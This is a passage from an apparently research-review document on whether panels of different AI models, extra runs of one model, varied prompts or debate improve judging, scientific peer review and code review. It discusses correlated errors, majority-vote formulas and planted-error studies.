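
score = first error rate + second error rate − share that both get wrong

One way to score the diversity of two models is to take the share of questions that at least one of them gets wrong. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of questions, and never on the same ones, score 20%. Two models that are each wrong on 40% of questions, and both wrong on 30%, score 50%, so they look more diverse even though their errors overlap heavily. In Donghwan Kim's tests, this score had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the group's average error rate, and groups with higher scores tended to gain less from voting. Among groups of similar accuracy, higher scores went with slightly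 larger gains on MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA, but not on MuSiQue.

For three models, the share of questions that two of them both get wrong is more useful. A majority is wrong when at least two members are wrong. Adding up this share for the three possible pairs counts every question that all three get wrong three times, so

majority's error rate = sum of the three pairs' shared error rates − 2 × share that all three get wrong

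Suppose each pair in a panel of three models shares errors on 10% of questions, and all three models fail on 6%. The majority is then wrong on 30% − 12%, or 18%, of questions. That is two points better than the panel's best member if that member is wrong on 20%, but three points worse if it is wrong on 15%.

Donghwan Kim recommends measuring each model's accuracy first, then looking for models of similar accuracy that make different errors. The final test should compare the chosen panel with the best single model on questions not used to choose either. Kim has not tested whether this procedure produces better panels.

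### Other tasks and newer judges

Language inference tasks may exaggerate the overlap because so many of their answers are disputed, but newer judges also share errors on other kinds of work. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared AI judges that marked essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies against lists of criteria. The judges included three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted mark without writing any text. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts still repeated the same mistake, when about 50% would be expected if the errors were unrelated.

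Much of this overlap could come from a shared standard. On six of the seven collections with graded scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower marks on average than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention. On essays by language learners, a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, gave the same mark as the raters about half the time, while the language models and Jev did so 13% to 30% of the time. So judges don't all have to share the same standard, though the Decider's most confident errors also overlapped heavily with the language models'.

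Voting did better in *SynthAVE*, the test on product descriptions. Its 21 judges (seven models with three prompts each) amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes, but their majority was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. Panels of three judges from different model families, all using the same prompt, averaged 91.8%, while panels of one family using three prompts averaged 89.9%. Varying the model therefore helped more than varying the prompt, although the average three-family panel was still slightly less accurate than the best single judge.

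The scoring may explain part of the full panel's advantage. *SynthAVE* counted the label that came with the data as correct whenever the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened for 89% of products. An expert who checked 400 of these cases disagreed with the majority in 12. The panel therefore got credit for some wrong verdicts, while a judge that correctly dissented lost credit. The expert overturned none of the 100 unanimous verdicts in the sample, so unanimity seems to be better evidence here than on disputed sentence pairs.

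A panel's makeup also matters when its judges choose between two answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found preferences linked to model family in all four families it tested, so adding judges from one family can change which answer wins. Most of these experiments record only a label or a preference. Kohli notes that judges' errors may overlap to a different degree in code review and other tasks with open-ended answers.

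## What several AI reviewers find in scientific papers and code

When AI reviewers list faults instead of picking a label, as judges do, a user can pool their findings. Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real paper, so many researchers plant errors themselves to measure what share of faults a panel finds.

### One hundred planted errors

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The errors came from a list of 62 types, including mistakes in statistics, measurement and causal reasoning. Litvak introduced some by changing a statement and others by deleting one. In one paper, Litvak removed the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

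Several versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini reviewed the altered papers, as did two commercial review services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. An AI judge then checked which comments matched a planted error. The table shows some of the results.

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Comments made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
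| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |
| All general models together | 91 | over 3,200 |
| Every system together | 93 | over 3,600 |

Together, the general models caught 20 more errors than the best model did alone. Litvak ran the general models three times on the same papers, and a model's repeat runs found no additional errors, so random variation between runs doesn't seem to explain the gain. Litvak notes, however, that other temperature settings might have produced more variety. The pool included older and newer models from the same company, and the same model with more and less reasoning. The 20 extra errors are good evidence for mixing models, but some of them may have come from mixing versions rather than companies.

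The models still missed many of the same errors. Litvak lists results for nine versions of the general models. By the coverage formula, nine independent reviewers with the same detection rates would all miss about one error in 2,000, but the general models all missed nine in 100.

Seven of the errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their preregistration (a public plan that researchers file before they collect data). Without this information, a reader cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the favourable ones, so a careful reviewer would ask for it. Reviewers can sometimes catch a changed number because it contradicts another number in the paper. A deleted statement often leaves no such contradiction,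 so they have to know what should be there.

Litvak did not check whether the other comments were right. Some probably were, because the original papers must have had faults of their own. But the general models together made about 320 comments per paper, including duplicates, and someone would have to sort through them to benefit from the pool.

False alarms can change which reviewer scores best. On *SciReview*, another test of how well models find errors in research, GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average, the most of the three models tested. When a single false alarm disqualified a run, GPT-5.4's score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%. A panel that pooled its members' findings would do even worse under this rule, since a false alarm from any member would disqualify the panel.

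### A reviewer built from three model families

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and were of four types: misrepresented citations, faulty numbers, faulty mathematics, and general problems such as an abstract that contradicts the results.

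One reviewer they tested was their own system, Skepthical. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write a report on a paper's general problems, GPT-5.1 merges the two reports, and GPT-5.4 reads the paper separately. Other parts download the cited papers, check equations with algebra software and recalculate numbers with short programs. The table compares Skepthical with single models. For false alarms, it gives the share of comments on unaltered papers in which the comment was clearly wrong.

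| Reviewer | Astrophysics: errors found | False alarms | Machine learning: errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37% | 6% | 51% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53% | 5% | 72% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61% | 3% | 81% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5, shorter prompt | 69% | 17% | 76% | 21% |
| Skepthical | 71% | 3% | 77% | 4% |

Skepthical found about as many errors as GPT-5.5 did with the shorter prompt, which mainly listed four types of error to look for. Far fewer of Skepthical's comments were false alarms. But Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics module to judge whether complaints about mathematics were right, which may have favoured their system. Complaints about mathematics were also the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of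 general complaints.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of mixing model families. Skepthical used several models and additional software, and Zubeldia and colleagues did not build an equally expensive system from one company's models. GPT-5.5, used as a single model, also had the advantage of being newer than the GPT models inside Skepthical.

The results for citations suggest that access to sources can matter more than the choice of models. With the long prompt, the three single models found an average of 17% of the citation errors in the astrophysics papers, while Skepthical, which read the cited papers, found 47%. In machine learning, the single models found 47% without opening a cited paper, and Skepthical found 53%. The models seem to have learned more of the machine learning literature, and more of the errors there could be recognised from general knowledge. If no model on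 a panel has learned what a cited paper found, giving the panel that paper will help more than adding another company's model.

Differences in procedure can also make reviewers complement each other. With the long prompt, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran its own calculations and found 91% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers. It had permission to download cited papers but never did, and found only 27% of the citation errors. There was almost no correlation (about 0.04) between the citation errors it found and those Skepthical found. By the formula for two checkers, the two systems together would find about 60% of the citation errors. Both systems rely at least partly on Claude Opus 4.7, so a user can get quite different findings without changing the underlying model.

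### How planted errors differ from real ones

The percentages in these tests depend heavily on how hard the researchers made the errors to find. The models found nearly all the errors in Litvak's first set, so Litvak made a harder one. *SciReview* set its levels of difficulty by testing errors on several leading models. A detection rate of 71% therefore applies only to the set of errors tested, and the model may find a different share of the faults in an ordinary paper.

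The mix of errors may also be unrealistic. Litvak spread the errors evenly over the types, but nobody knows how common each type is in published research. If omissions make up a large part of real errors, a pool of AI reviewers would find a smaller share of all errors than it did here.

Planted errors can also be easier to find because they don't fit the rest of the paper. If someone changes a sample size from 120 to 210 in one table, the text may still give 120, and a reviewer can notice the mismatch without knowing anything about the subject. An author who sincerely uses a faulty method will usually describe it consistently, so the reviewer has to know that the method is wrong to find the fault.

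A more basic limitation is that whoever plants an error has to know that it is one, so tests with planted errors are unlikely to include misconceptions that AI models share with a whole field of researchers. Agreement among reviewers is most misleading when they share such a misconception. The tests can still measure how much models' oversights overlap on the errors they do include.

### What scientists make of AI reviewers' criticisms

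Researchers can ask experts to judge what reviewers write about real papers, instead of planting errors. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Seungone Kim, Dongkeun Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers, and the rest came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models could open each paper's supplementary files and code and search the web.

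The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they judged how much it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Each paper's top-rated human | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Each paper's lowest-rated human | 79% | 36% |

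The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were worth making. One reason may be that the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, which left less room for minor complaints. They averaged 4.2 per paper, compared with 8.8 for the human reviewers.

Seungone Kim and colleagues measured how much reviewers repeated one another by comparing every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. They used GPT-5.4 to classify whether each pair made the same complaint about the same part of the paper, and its classifications agreed with human labels on 93% of 164 test pairs. Criticisms matched in 21% of comparisons between two AI reviewers, 3% between two human reviewers, and 5% between an AI and a human reviewer.

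AI reviewers' criticisms match each other more often than human reviewers' do, partly because the AI reviewers' lists are shorter. Suppose two reviewers share half of their criticisms. If each makes four, two of the 16 possible comparisons match (12.5%). If each makes eight, four of the 64 match (6.3%). The human reviews were about twice as long, so list length alone could make the AI reviewers look about twice as similar. The measured difference was about sixfold, so most of it must have another cause.

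Several AI reviewers still found more than one did. One AI reviewer raised 27% of the criticisms a given human reviewer had made, about the same share as another human reviewer did (26%). Three AI reviewers together raised 46%. That figure would have been 27% if all three had raised the same criticisms, and 61% if they had missed criticisms independently of one another. The two extra models therefore added a little more than half of what independent reviewers would have added.

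The cap of five criticisms probably affected this result too. When Seungone Kim and colleagues later let GPT-5.4 make up to 15, it found 42% of the human reviewers' best criticisms instead of 27%, and the quality of its criticisms did not fall. Under a tight limit, a second model may seem to add a new criticism that the first model would also have made if allowed more.

The AI reviewers also found faults that people had missed. Twenty-six percent of their criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and the scientists considered 82% of these correct. Some of these came from reading the submitted code, which human reviewers rarely have time to do. In a paper on quantum physics, GPT-5.2 pointed out that the main formula in the text did not match the algorithm. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed that the reviewer had consulted the code.

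But the AI reviewers also shared weaknesses. The scientists complained most often that the reviewers ignored the customs of a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing details that research teams at CERN normally keep within the collaboration. The reviewers also often reported that something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude said a study of air pollution had failed to correct a known bias, although the paper described the correction in detail.

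A large trial at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence had similar results. The organisers added an AI review to the human reviews of 22,977 submissions and then surveyed the participants (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*), who rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. Human reviewers reported that the AI reviews raised points a person would have struggled to catch, but missed others a person would probably have caught. Adding a person to a panel that already has an AI reviewer may therefore bring in more new criticisms than adding another AI model.

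### One excellent reviewer is not a panel

Newer models may write better reviews than people do. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 with well-paid experts who had reviewed 124 draft papers for a service at Harvard University. GPT-5.5 judged the reviews and rated the AI reviews higher on every criterion. Incorrect claims were about a third as common in the AI reviews as in the experts' reviews.

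An AI judge might simply prefer text written by AI. To test this, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and also asked former journal editors to judge a sample without knowing who wrote each review. The editors preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

Each setup produced one AI review per paper, so the experiment does not test whether a second model would have added anything. King and Worthington also note that they did not measure the collective effects of switching to AI reviewers. A single model could review every paper better than a typical expert and still miss the same kind of fault in all of them. When a human reviewer habitually overlooks a fault, the paper has a good chance of getting a different reviewer at the next journal.

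### Reviews that repeat one another

Many human reviewers now use AI models to write or polish their reviews, and this is already making conference reviews of the same paper more alike. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used GPT-6 Luna to list the problems each review raised and match them across reviews of the same paper. For each pair of reviews, Gusev divided the number of shared problems by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR, a large machine learning conference, this overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027.

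AI use seems to explain part of the rise. Two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Similar wording accounted for little of this difference, since overlap rose by less than one point when Gusev had an AI model rewrite human reviews from before ChatGPT. But overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Those reviewers may have used AI in ways the detector missed, or something else may have changed.

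Despite the repetition, a third review still contributed a lot. For the 2026 conference, it raised an average of 6.12 problems that the other two had not. For 2027, the average was 5.46, about three-quarters of all the problems it raised. Gusev's data do not show which AI models the reviewers used, so it is unclear whether using different models would have reduced the overlap.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had AI agents review 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The average cosine similarity between reviews of the same paper was 0.88 for the AI reviewers and 0.81 for the human ones. These figures include similarities in style and topic, so they are weaker evidence of shared criticisms than Gusev's counts. The AI reviewers also asked stock questions. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22%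 of the papers. Such questions suit almost any paper, so they make the list longer without showing that the reviewer found anything.

### Scores from a panel of AI reviewers

Conferences and journals want a recommendation as well as a list of faults, and AI reviewers differ widely in how strict their recommendations are. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) had four models review 200 articles already published in leading journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all 200. A recommendation that never changes does not help an editor choose between papers, even if some of the criticism behind it is right.

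The researchers planted one flaw in each article's methods or statistics. The weakest model detected 17.0% of the flaws, and the strongest detected 60.5%.

Which model family reviews more strictly varies between studies. At Agents4Science, GPT-5 gave lower scores than Claude. But in Baumann and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.1 averaged 7.3, Claude 6.1 and human reviewers 4.3. The prompt, the model version and the papers probably all affect how strict a model is, so an organiser can't correct for strictness using figures from another conference.

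Correcting for strictness would still leave the errors that models share. Wei, Mueller and colleagues tested how much such errors limit a panel in *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (2026). They gave 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences to as many as eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen. The submissions dated from 2021 to 2025, and the conferences had kept the human reviews, authors' replies, discussions and final decisions.

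Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as human reviewers agreed with one another, and Kimi K3 did best. But a panel of all eight scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers' errors, so additional models mostly repeated mistakes already in the average. Kohli's nine judges similarly provided only about two effective votes.

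The pooled reviews of the panel's eight models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, whereas Litvak's general models missed 9% of planted errors. But human reviewers miss many of one another's criticisms too. In Seungone Kim and colleagues' data, a second human reviewer missed about 74% of the first one's criticisms. The panel study and Kim's used different papers and different ways of matching criticisms, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

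Wei and colleagues measured the models' agreement with human reviewers, which doesn't show whether the models were right. A human reviewer's complaint counts as a weakness that the models should have found, even if it was mistaken or a matter of taste. The main measure also gives the models no credit for real faults that only they noticed, as Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) points out. Human verdicts are also unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same submissions separately, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

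Scores from AI-generated reviews also predict a conference's decisions less well than human scores do. Baumann and colleagues compared the two on 8,015 ICLR submissions that had at least one review of each kind. For a randomly chosen pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the human scores rank the accepted paper higher about 82% of the time, and the AI scores about 71%. Both kinds were among the official reviews, so the decision-makers could take both into account. In the separate experiment with AI agents, scores correlated at 0.49 between AI reviewers but only 0.15 between AI and human reviewers, which suggests that the AI reviewers share a standard that human reviewers don't.

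### Why a list can succeed where a score fails

A group of models can be good at finding faults but poor at scoring papers, because averaging their scores discards much of what they found. Suppose a faultless paper deserves 8 points and each serious fault lowers the score by 2, so a paper with three serious faults deserves a 2. If three reviewers each find a different fault, each gives the paper a 6, and the panel's average is also 6.

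The reviewers gave identical scores, so averaging them gains nothing, even though the reviewers noticed completely different things. Their combined list contains all three faults, and an editor who checks it can work out that the paper deserves a 2.

When only one of three reviewers finds a fault, averaging their scores cuts its effect to a third, whereas a pooled list of their findings keeps it in full. Differences in what reviewers notice can therefore help someone who reads the reviews a great deal while adding almost nothing for someone who reads only the average score.

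Scores also depend on matters that are hard to check, such as whether a result is new or important enough. If all the models overrate polished but unoriginal papers, the average score for those papers will be too high, and no simple check will correct it. Many of the faults that reviewers list are easier to check, because an editor can compare the abstract with the results or open the cited paper.

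A list of criticisms is useful only if someone has time to check it. In Seungone Kim and colleagues' study, the three AI reviewers together made about 13 criticisms per paper, of which about two were wrong. An author could go through these in an afternoon. The hundreds of comments per paper in Litvak's experiment would take much longer, even with duplicates removed. Limiting the number of criticisms makes pooling practical but loses some real faults, so the best limit depends on how much harm a missed fault would do.

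### When reviewers read one another's reviews

In principle, discussion should solve the problem in the example with three faults. If each reviewer reads the other two reviews, all three learn about every fault and can lower their scores to 2. Many conferences have a discussion stage partly for this reason.

AI reviewers did not benefit in this way. When Wei and colleagues let the models read one another's reviews, the models' scores moved closer together but did not agree more closely with human assessments. Errors the models shared persisted through the authors' replies, the discussion and the final decision.

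When reviewers' scores move closer together, individual reviewers can look better even if the panel does not improve. In the earlier example, three reviewers estimated a true value of 8 as 6, 8 and 13, for an average of 9. If discussion moves all three to 9, their average squared error falls from 9.67 to 1, but the panel's answer is still 9. The panel also loses the large spread, which was a warning that its answer might be wrong.

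Wei and colleagues also gave the reviews to nine models that acted as area chairs, the senior reviewers who recommend which papers to accept. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. Newsroom America describes a rejected paper that all nine recommended accepting when they read the AI reviews, though most recommended rejecting it when they read the human reviews.

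The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI reviews, because the conferences based their decisions partly on those same human reviews. A model that reads them sees some of the reasons for the decision it has to match. It is still worrying that nine area chairs could be unanimous and disagree with the conference twice as often, because an organiser who saw only their recommendations would have no sign that anything was in doubt.

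Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, which included using more diverse models, pointing out weaknesses the reviewers had missed, and discouraging the models from conforming. None met the test's requirement to both restore independent judgement and improve the panel's scores, but some may have helped with one of the two.

Organisers can at least avoid losing independent findings by collecting every review before any reviewer sees another, and by keeping the original fault lists and scores after the discussion. An editor can then see which faults only one reviewer raised, and whether a reviewer who later changed a score had learned of a new fault or just followed the others.

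### Does the same hold for code?

Pooling several models' findings should work well for computer code, because a programmer can often confirm a suspected defect by running a test. Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, examined 18 reviews from one software team, which had two to four models check each piece of work separately. Of the 154 confirmed defects in the answer key, 87 (56.5%) were found by only one model each, and no model found more than about 64% of the defects in the work it reviewed.

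These figures probably exaggerate how well a panel does. The answer keys consist almost entirely of defects that at least one of the models reported, so a defect that all of them missed usually does not count. A Claude model also drafted the answer keys and was one of the reviewers, although a person checked its drafts.

Another problem with Stone's estimate of what each additional company contributes is that it counts a company as having missed every defect in code its models never saw. Kimi, for example, found 47% of the defects in the code it reviewed but only 31% of the full set. One company's models found 34% of the defects on average and two companies' models found 57%, but part of that increase comes from the second company's models reviewing different code.

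Comparing two models on the same code avoids this problem. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-max found 67 confirmed defects in the work that both reviewed, but only 30 of these appeared in both reviews, so either model alone would have missed many. A second review by GPT-5.5 might also have found some of the defects that only Qwen found, but Stone had no repeat runs of one model on unchanged code to check this.

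## Different models compared with more runs, other prompts or discussion

Instead of asking another company's model, a user can get a second answer by running the first model again, giving it a different prompt, or having several copies of it discuss the problem. Each of these methods may find something new, so a mixed panel is worth the trouble only if it does better than they do for the same money.

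### A fair comparison

A fair test compares the panel with repeated runs of the best single model, gives both the same budget, and combines both sets of answers by the same rule. Many published tests instead compare a whole team with one run of one model, which can be misleading. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), a debate among five copies of a model did better than a single run but worse than a majority vote of the five copies' first answers, taken before any debate. Average accuracy over 14 combinations of model and test was 67.0% for the single run, 71.5% for the debate and 74.7% for the vote.

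In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) re-examined nine studies of AI teams. The team beat a single run in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these its lead disappeared when it was compared with several runs combined by a fixed rule. Six of the nine studies were designed to audit earlier claims about teams, so they are not a random sample.

Equal budgets are also hard to define, because models that discuss a problem have to read one another's answers, and users pay for that text too. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, a three-round debate among five copies of the same model used about as many tokens as 22 separate answers.

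### What more runs can and cannot fix

Repeating a model's runs averages out random variation, so a majority vote is more likely to return the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model answers one yes-or-no question correctly on 60% of runs and another on 30%. A majority of nine runs is right 73% of the time on the first question and 10% of the time on the second. Average accuracy over the two questions falls from 45% for a single run to 42% for the vote.

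*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* ran Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each of 48 difficult science questions. On average, 94% of the runs gave the same answer, but the most common answer was right on 58% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent, but its most common answer was right on 63%. A user who saw ten runs of Opus agree would have had little reason to suspect a mistake.

### Six runs of the best model against six models

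*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best-known evidence for mixing models. In its method, several models each answer a request, and another model, the aggregator, combines their answers into one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge measures answers against GPT-4's, a mixture of open models won 65.1% of the time, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni.

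Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, kept the method but took all six answers from one model, WizardLM. This version won 65.7% of the time, compared with 59.1% for their own mixture of six models. WizardLM alone won 53.1% of the time, so the mixture still improved on its best member. But the other five models won only 25% to 44% of the time, and their weaker answers probably lowered the mixture's win rate.

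They then used three small models, one best at general knowledge (MMLU), one at predicting what computer code does (CRUX) and one at mathematics (MATH). The table shows accuracy without an aggregator in the first row and with the same aggregator in all the others.

| Source of the answers | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of the best model for the test | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of 13 mixtures of six answers | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
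| Six runs of the best model for the test | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |

Six runs of the right specialist beat every mixture on all three tests. On MATH, a single run of the specialist did even better, because the aggregator was much weaker at mathematics and made some good answers worse.

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* explains this as a trade-off between quality and diversity. Across about 70 sets of answers per test, the researchers measured the answers' average accuracy and how much they differed. An increase of one standard deviation in accuracy went with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points in the final result, while the same increase in diversity went with a gain of 1.4 to 2.8 points. Diversity therefore helps, but adding a weak model to get it often lowers accuracy enough to outweigh the benefit.

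Choosing the specialist also takes knowledge that a user may lack. When questions from all three tests were combined, six runs of the best all-round model averaged 59.7%, and two of the 13 mixtures of models did slightly better, at 59.9% and 60.0%. Mixing models didn't always help, even when the two were equally good. Llama and Qwen models that each scored about 66% on MMLU reached 70.7% when mixed, compared with 69.0% for six runs of Qwen and 71.3% for six runs of Llama.

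### Four models against 32 runs

Newer experiments give more support to mixing models. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solve the same problems once, and took the most common answer. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, that answer was right 70.0% of the time. The most common answer from 32 runs of Qwen3-235B alone was right only 43.3% of the time, and its score had stopped improving after about eight runs.

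Liu attributes the gain to less similar errors. The average error correlation was 0.68 between runs of one model, 0.52 between three Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between models from the four families. Most of the drop came from using different models, even from the same family. On three of the five tests, the Qwen models' errors were slightly less correlated than those of the mixed families.

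The comparison with 32 runs of Qwen also exaggerates the benefit of using different models, because Qwen was one of the panel's weaker members on this competition. Removing it raised the panel's score from 70% to 77%, while removing Claude or Kimi lowered it to 50%. Many runs of Claude or Kimi might have come much closer to the panel's score.

Liu partly corrected for this by averaging the repeated-run results over all four models, so that both sides had the same average accuracy. Different models still led by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points on the 2024 competition, or about four or five problems. On the 2025 competition and a set of graduate science questions, the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points. Liu concedes that when members differ greatly in strength, voting does not beat the best member.

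*Multi-agent decision making* (2026) has a similar gap in its evidence. A vote among Qwen, Falcon and Gemma models beat a vote among five runs of the Qwen model by about two percentage points on each of three tests, but Falcon or Gemma may simply have been better than Qwen at those tests.

Chen came closer to a fair test by choosing six models with similar accuracy on MMLU-Pro and using the best of them as the baseline. Three different models beat three runs of the best one by an average of 2.7 points. The correlation between different models' errors was 0.42, compared with 0.80 between runs of the same model. On a mathematics test, where the different models' errors were more alike (0.59), the lead was 2.0 points, which could have been chance.

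When Chen instead tried all 455 groups of three from 15 models, without matching their accuracy, majority votes scored on average 2 points lower than the group's best member on easier tests and 10 points lower on MMLU-Pro. Mixing models seems to help modestly when the members are about equally good.

### Questions that every model fails

No vote can produce an answer that none of the voters gave. Chen uses this to set a limit on what any panel can gain:

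largest possible gain = 1 − share of questions that every member fails − accuracy of the best member

Chen's 67 models all failed on the same 5.2% of one set of mathematics problems, and the best model was right on 83.6%. Choosing perfectly among the 67 answers could therefore add at most 11.2 percentage points to the best model's score. A discussion or an aggregator can in principle exceed this limit, because it can produce an answer that no model gave at first.

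Real methods of choosing a model fall well short of the limit. Chen trained three programs to predict from a question which of 15 models would answer it best. The most successful captured 9% of the possible gain, too little to distinguish from chance. In a fourth method, GPT-5-mini was given each question with a description of every model's strengths, and it picked the same model every time.

The limit also depends on the form of the question. On 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right. When Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, there were ten questions that no model got right. With four options and dozens of models, at least one usually guesses correctly. A review is also written without options, so multiple-choice tests probably make models look more complementary than they would be as reviewers.

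### Other prompts and assigned roles

Giving one model several roles, such as a sceptic and a specialist, is an easier way to get variety. The roles change how the answers read, but it is less clear whether they change which mistakes the answers contain.

In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) varied roles and models separately, using three small models and teams of 2 to 16 agents. The table shows the highest accuracy that voting reached at any team size.

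| Team | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 65.5% |
| One model, different roles | 66.0% |
| Different models, one prompt | 71.5% |
| Different models and different roles | 76.9% |

Giving a single model different roles added only half a point. On a set of school science questions, roles made the texts more varied in meaning than different models did, but raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 for different models. So the roles mostly changed the wording and reasoning. When the models also differed, roles added more than five points.

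Yang and colleagues also report that two agents with different models and roles did better than 16 identical ones (67.7% against 65.3%). But the figure for identical agents is an average over the three models, so the comparison shows that mixing beats picking a model at random, not that it beats using the best of the three.

Roles can also lower accuracy. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) gave debating copies of 23 open models unusual personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points on three tests. Very different personas lowered it less, but making the personas more different did not make the copies' first answers disagree more often. The loss was smaller for stronger models, so it might not occur in frontier models. Using more varied temperatures had no detectable effect.

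The choice of role matters too. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), one model checked claims against evidence as an advocate, a domain expert and a sceptic. Across four datasets, the correlation between the advocate's and the expert's errors ranged from 0.67 to 0.93. The sceptic's errors correlated much less with the advocate's on two of the datasets (0.29 and 0.38). Since the advocate and the expert usually voted together, they could outvote the sceptic even when it was right.

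Choosing panel members whose errors are less similar does not guarantee a more accurate vote. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) compared two sets of personas that judged how alike stories were. The more distinctive set had less correlated errors (0.39, compared with 0.46 for the other set), but its members were individually less accurate, and the accuracy of the two sets' votes was within a point of each other.

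Using several prompts seems to help more when each one gives the model a different task. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) used 12 prompts that each directed a model to a different aspect of a proof. Combining the 12 verdicts worked better than running the best single prompt 12 times. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt did little better than a basic prompt. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) found that having one model vote on several interpretations of a yes-or-no question often worked better than having different models vote on one interpretation. A reviewer told to recalculate every table will look at things that a general reviewer passes over, even if both are the same model.

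### Discussion

In a debate, models answer separately, read one another's answers and may then change their own. If all of them started with the same paper, discussion cannot bring in new evidence about it. It can only help them use what they have. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple rule for when that improves accuracy. Let p be the share of members that are right, c the probability that discussion corrects a wrong member, and s the probability that it spoils a right one. Then

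change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − ps

This is positive only if p is below c/(c + s). Suppose discussion corrects 30% of wrong answers (c) and spoils 10% of right ones (s). A group that starts at 60% gains 6 percentage points, but a group that starts at 90% loses 6, because it has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct. The rule assumes that c and s don't depend on how many members are right, which is unlikely to hold exactly.

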